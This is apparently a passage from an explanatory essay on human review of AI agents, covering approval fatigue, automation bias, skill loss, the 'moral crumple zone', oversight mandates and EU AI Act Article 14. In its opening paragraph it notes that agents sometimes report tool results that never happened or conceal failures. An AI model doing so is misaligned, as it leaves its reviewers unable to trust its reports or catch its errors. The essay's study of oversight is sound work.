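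*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews how people behave in this role. Users who have to keep approving requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also have to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and permitted while trying to finish their own task. One study cited in the paper found that experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right. But agents sometimes report tool results that never happened or conceal a failure, and a person who relies on the agent's account will miss those cases.

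The evidence in the review comes mostly from interviews, self-reports and older research on automation. It gives good reason to expect that people miss a lot, but it does not show how much. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could make later systems worse, because developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. Developers may then train the next model on an approval that nobody thought about, as if the action had been a good one.

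One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut its requests for permission by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, an agent that would otherwise make 100 requests a day would make 16, leaving its user more time to consider each. This remedy would appeal less to a department head who likes being asked.

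### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when there is evidence against it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

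Training in AI does not necessarily solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received only correct advice. Neither experiment had a group that worked without advice, so each gap may reflect both how much good advice helped and how much bad advice misled.

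Ordinary experience may do little to correct automation bias. If an agent makes one serious error in every 5,000 requests and a reviewer sees 100 requests a day, the reviewer will go ten working weeks, on average, between serious errors. On almost every day in between, the reviewer will be rewarded for trusting the agent. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. They offer this as a hypothesis about how trust grows and do not measure the gap in any workplace.

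Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation," the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, yet operators must still step in when something unusual happens. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skill can decline within months. Before their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients. A few months afterward, doctors at the same clinics found one in 22% of the patients they examined without the AI. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

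Loss of skill is a particular problem for a manager who keeps an approval step to preserve authority. If agents and clerks do all the underlying work, the manager keeps the right to refuse payments but becomes less able to recognize bad ones. Colleagues may not notice because the manager still signs everything.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over the system. The name refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that blaming the human operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

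One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was leaking coolant, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening. They did make mistakes, but the designers had given them a panel that made the problem hard to diagnose.

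Cigna's medical directors partly fit the description. Their names were on the refusal letters, and van Terheyden first suspected that the doctor who signed his had not taken much care. But they had more freedom than the operators at Three Mile Island, because a licensed doctor can decline to sign something unread, even if they might lose their job for it. The patients sued the company, not the doctors, so the signatures have so far done little to protect Cigna from legal blame.

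A firm could still keep a person in charge of an AI agent mainly to have someone to blame. This is a version of the compliance motive, but it conflicts with the control motive, since a manager who values authority would not want responsibility for 200 payments an hour that nobody could check. More likely, the manager keeps the right to set the rules and a junior employee approves the payments. Whether that employee can refuse, slow down or report a problem without punishment is a good sign of whether the firm expects the review to catch anything.

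### Does required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they cannot reliably tell an algorithm's good recommendations from its bad ones. He says the policies then legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

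The harm he describes can be larger than the benefit of review. Suppose an agency's algorithm would wrongly refuse benefits to 1,000 people a year, and reviewers catch 10% of the mistakes, leaving 900. If politicians let the agency use the algorithm on twice as many cases because they were promised human review, it will wrongly refuse 1,800 people a year. That is 800 more than without review, even though each decision is a little safer.

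Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the agency's case.

The strongest reply is that even weak review has value. It may deter abuse, because the people who set up a system know that someone could question any case. It links each decision to a named person, so a court or a journalist knows whom to ask first. It also preserves the firm's ability to intervene, which is hard to rebuild once the firm has dismissed the reviewers and nobody left knows how to do the work.

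The Cigna case supports part of this reply. Although requiring a doctor's review did not produce careful reviews, it gave patients a legal claim when their more direct one failed, and the doctors' scorecards showed journalists how quickly Cigna was refusing claims. If the law had let software refuse claims without a doctor, there might have been no scorecards and no broken promise. But this protection came late, and patients who paid their bills in 2022 will wait until at least the end of 2027 for a trial.

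Which side is right depends on what would happen without the requirement. If a firm or agency would use the system anyway, without oversight, weak review is a small improvement. If people accept the system only because they believe the review works, Green's objection is much stronger. Much of the reply also depends on the reviewer keeping some skill and the firm keeping honest records, and requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't ensure either.

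### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires more of human oversight than most laws do. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to:

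- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

A separate article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

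Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts, so a human on the loop can be enough. The article also sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Its requirement that people remain aware of automation bias may not help much, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance rules list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether anyone realistically can.

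The EU originally planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and setting prices for health insurance. The duties will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so firms choose most of the approval steps they now use for such agents. Those steps are therefore better evidence of what firms want than steps required by law.

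### Two kinds of review compared

The table compares Cigna's system, as ProPublica described it, with the signs of review kept to preserve authority and the signs of review designed to prevent harm.

| | Kept for control | Designed for safety | Cigna's PxDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Everything from one department | Actions that are large, unusual or hard to reverse | Claims too cheap to be worth a full review |
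| Timing | Whenever the manager is free | Before harm becomes hard to undo | After the software has chosen to refuse |
| Reviewer's skill | Seniority matters most | Knows the work and stays in practice | Licensed doctors who did not see the records |
| Stop authority | Senior people only | Whoever is likely to see trouble first | No clear role; patients could appeal |
| Measurement | Approvals given | Share of known errors caught | Claims cleared per month |

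PxDx matches neither description well, as one would expect if Cigna cared mainly about cost and compliance.

Researchers have proposed several ways to design review for safety. Kasneci and Kasneci would let agents take low-risk actions alone, require a person to confirm medium-risk actions with the evidence in view, and send high-risk actions through an independent check. They also suggest that reviewers explain important decisions in their own words, which would be very hard for someone reviewing 50 at a time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers before they tire, training them to recognize fatigue, and giving them work that preserves their skills. These measures are expensive, so a firm that adopts them probably expects the review to catch problems, though a firm that doesn't may be unable to afford them.

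The authority to stop an agent needs separate attention, because a person can have the right to approve an agent's actions but no way to halt it once it is running. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list the ability to interrupt an agent and human oversight as two different principles. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The person also has to notice the problem in time, know what stopping the agent will do, and feel free to press the button.

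The most revealing difference is probably whether a firm measures how well its reviewers perform. It can plant errors to see if they catch them, and it can check their decisions against what happened later, as economists did with recruiters who made exceptions to hiring tests.

### An experiment that would compare them

Few studies directly compare the two kinds of review. Experiments on automation bias vary the machine's advice but not the reason for having a reviewer, and studies of authority seldom measure the harm that review prevents. A firm that uses agents to pay suppliers could run a suitable experiment in a few months.

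The company would randomly divide its purchasing teams into two groups. In the first, the head of each department would approve every payment. In the second, trained reviewers would check only payments that were large, unusual or hard to recover, and could stop the agent immediately. Both groups would spend the same total time on review, so that neither had the advantage of working longer. After telling staff that such tests would take place, auditors would put faulty invoices into both queues, with a block to keep any money from leaving the company.

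The main result should be how much money each group would have lost, because the second group is bound to miss some faults in small payments that nobody checks. The firm should also record delays and good payments that reviewers refused. If department heads caught 50% of the serious faults and trained reviewers caught 65%, each group would need about 170 such faults to give the experiment a good chance of detecting the difference. Each group would need more if results varied a lot between reviewers.

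This experiment would show which kind of review works better, but not why the firm chose its current one. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several firms, give the managers the results, and return a year later to see what had changed. If the trained reviewers had prevented more losses at no extra cost, a manager who had kept the old arrangement for safety should be willing to change it. It would be much harder to explain why a manager still insisted on approving every payment, with no legal reason, unless that manager wanted control.
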